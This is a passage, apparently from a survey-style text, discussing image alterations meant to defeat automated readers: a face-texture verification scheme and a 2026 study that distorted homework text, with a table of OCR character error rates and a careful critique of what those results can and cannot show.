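where $C$ is the correct label, $D$ is the old classifier's output on the new images, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the output is known. The measure is 1 if the output settles the label and 0 if it reveals nothing. They used only textures that scored below 0.75.

Chen and colleagues report that the scheme worked against the face detectors and image classifiers of the time. Requiring ten correct answers also helps the website, because a program with 90% accuracy on each face would pass only about 35% of the time, assuming independent errors. But the scheme depends on attackers having to collect and label images in each new style. Vision-language models can answer questions about pictures without being trained on each style, and experiments from 2020 can't show whether the scheme would stop them.

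### Altered homework in 2026

Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tried to make homework readable to students but hard to copy into a chatbot. They changed the spacing and opacity of the text and added stripes and specks. The table shows character error rates for three text readers on nine university assignments and a collection of school reading passages:

| Reader | Assignments, plain | Assignments, altered | Passages, plain | Passages, altered |
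|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 7.3% | 81.1% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 38.8% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 0.8% | 90.4% |

GOT-OCR2 has the lowest error on the altered assignments and the highest on the altered passages, while Tesseract does the reverse, so neither result alone shows which is more robust. GOT-OCR2 also misread nearly a third of the characters in the plain assignments, so its small drop in accuracy on the altered ones is weak evidence of how well it tolerates the alterations.

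Some of these errors probably have little to do with recognising letters. A program that returns no text has a character error rate of exactly 100%, so Tesseract may have failed to find the text in the altered assignments. On the altered passages, it got most characters right but 99.9% of words wrong. Spaces affect only the word score, so the wider spacing may have led it to split words in the wrong places.

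Salaun and colleagues then gave the extracted text to ChatGPT and asked it to complete the assignments. ChatGPT relied on a separate text reader and never received the images, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a vision-language model would read a screenshot, which a student could upload directly.
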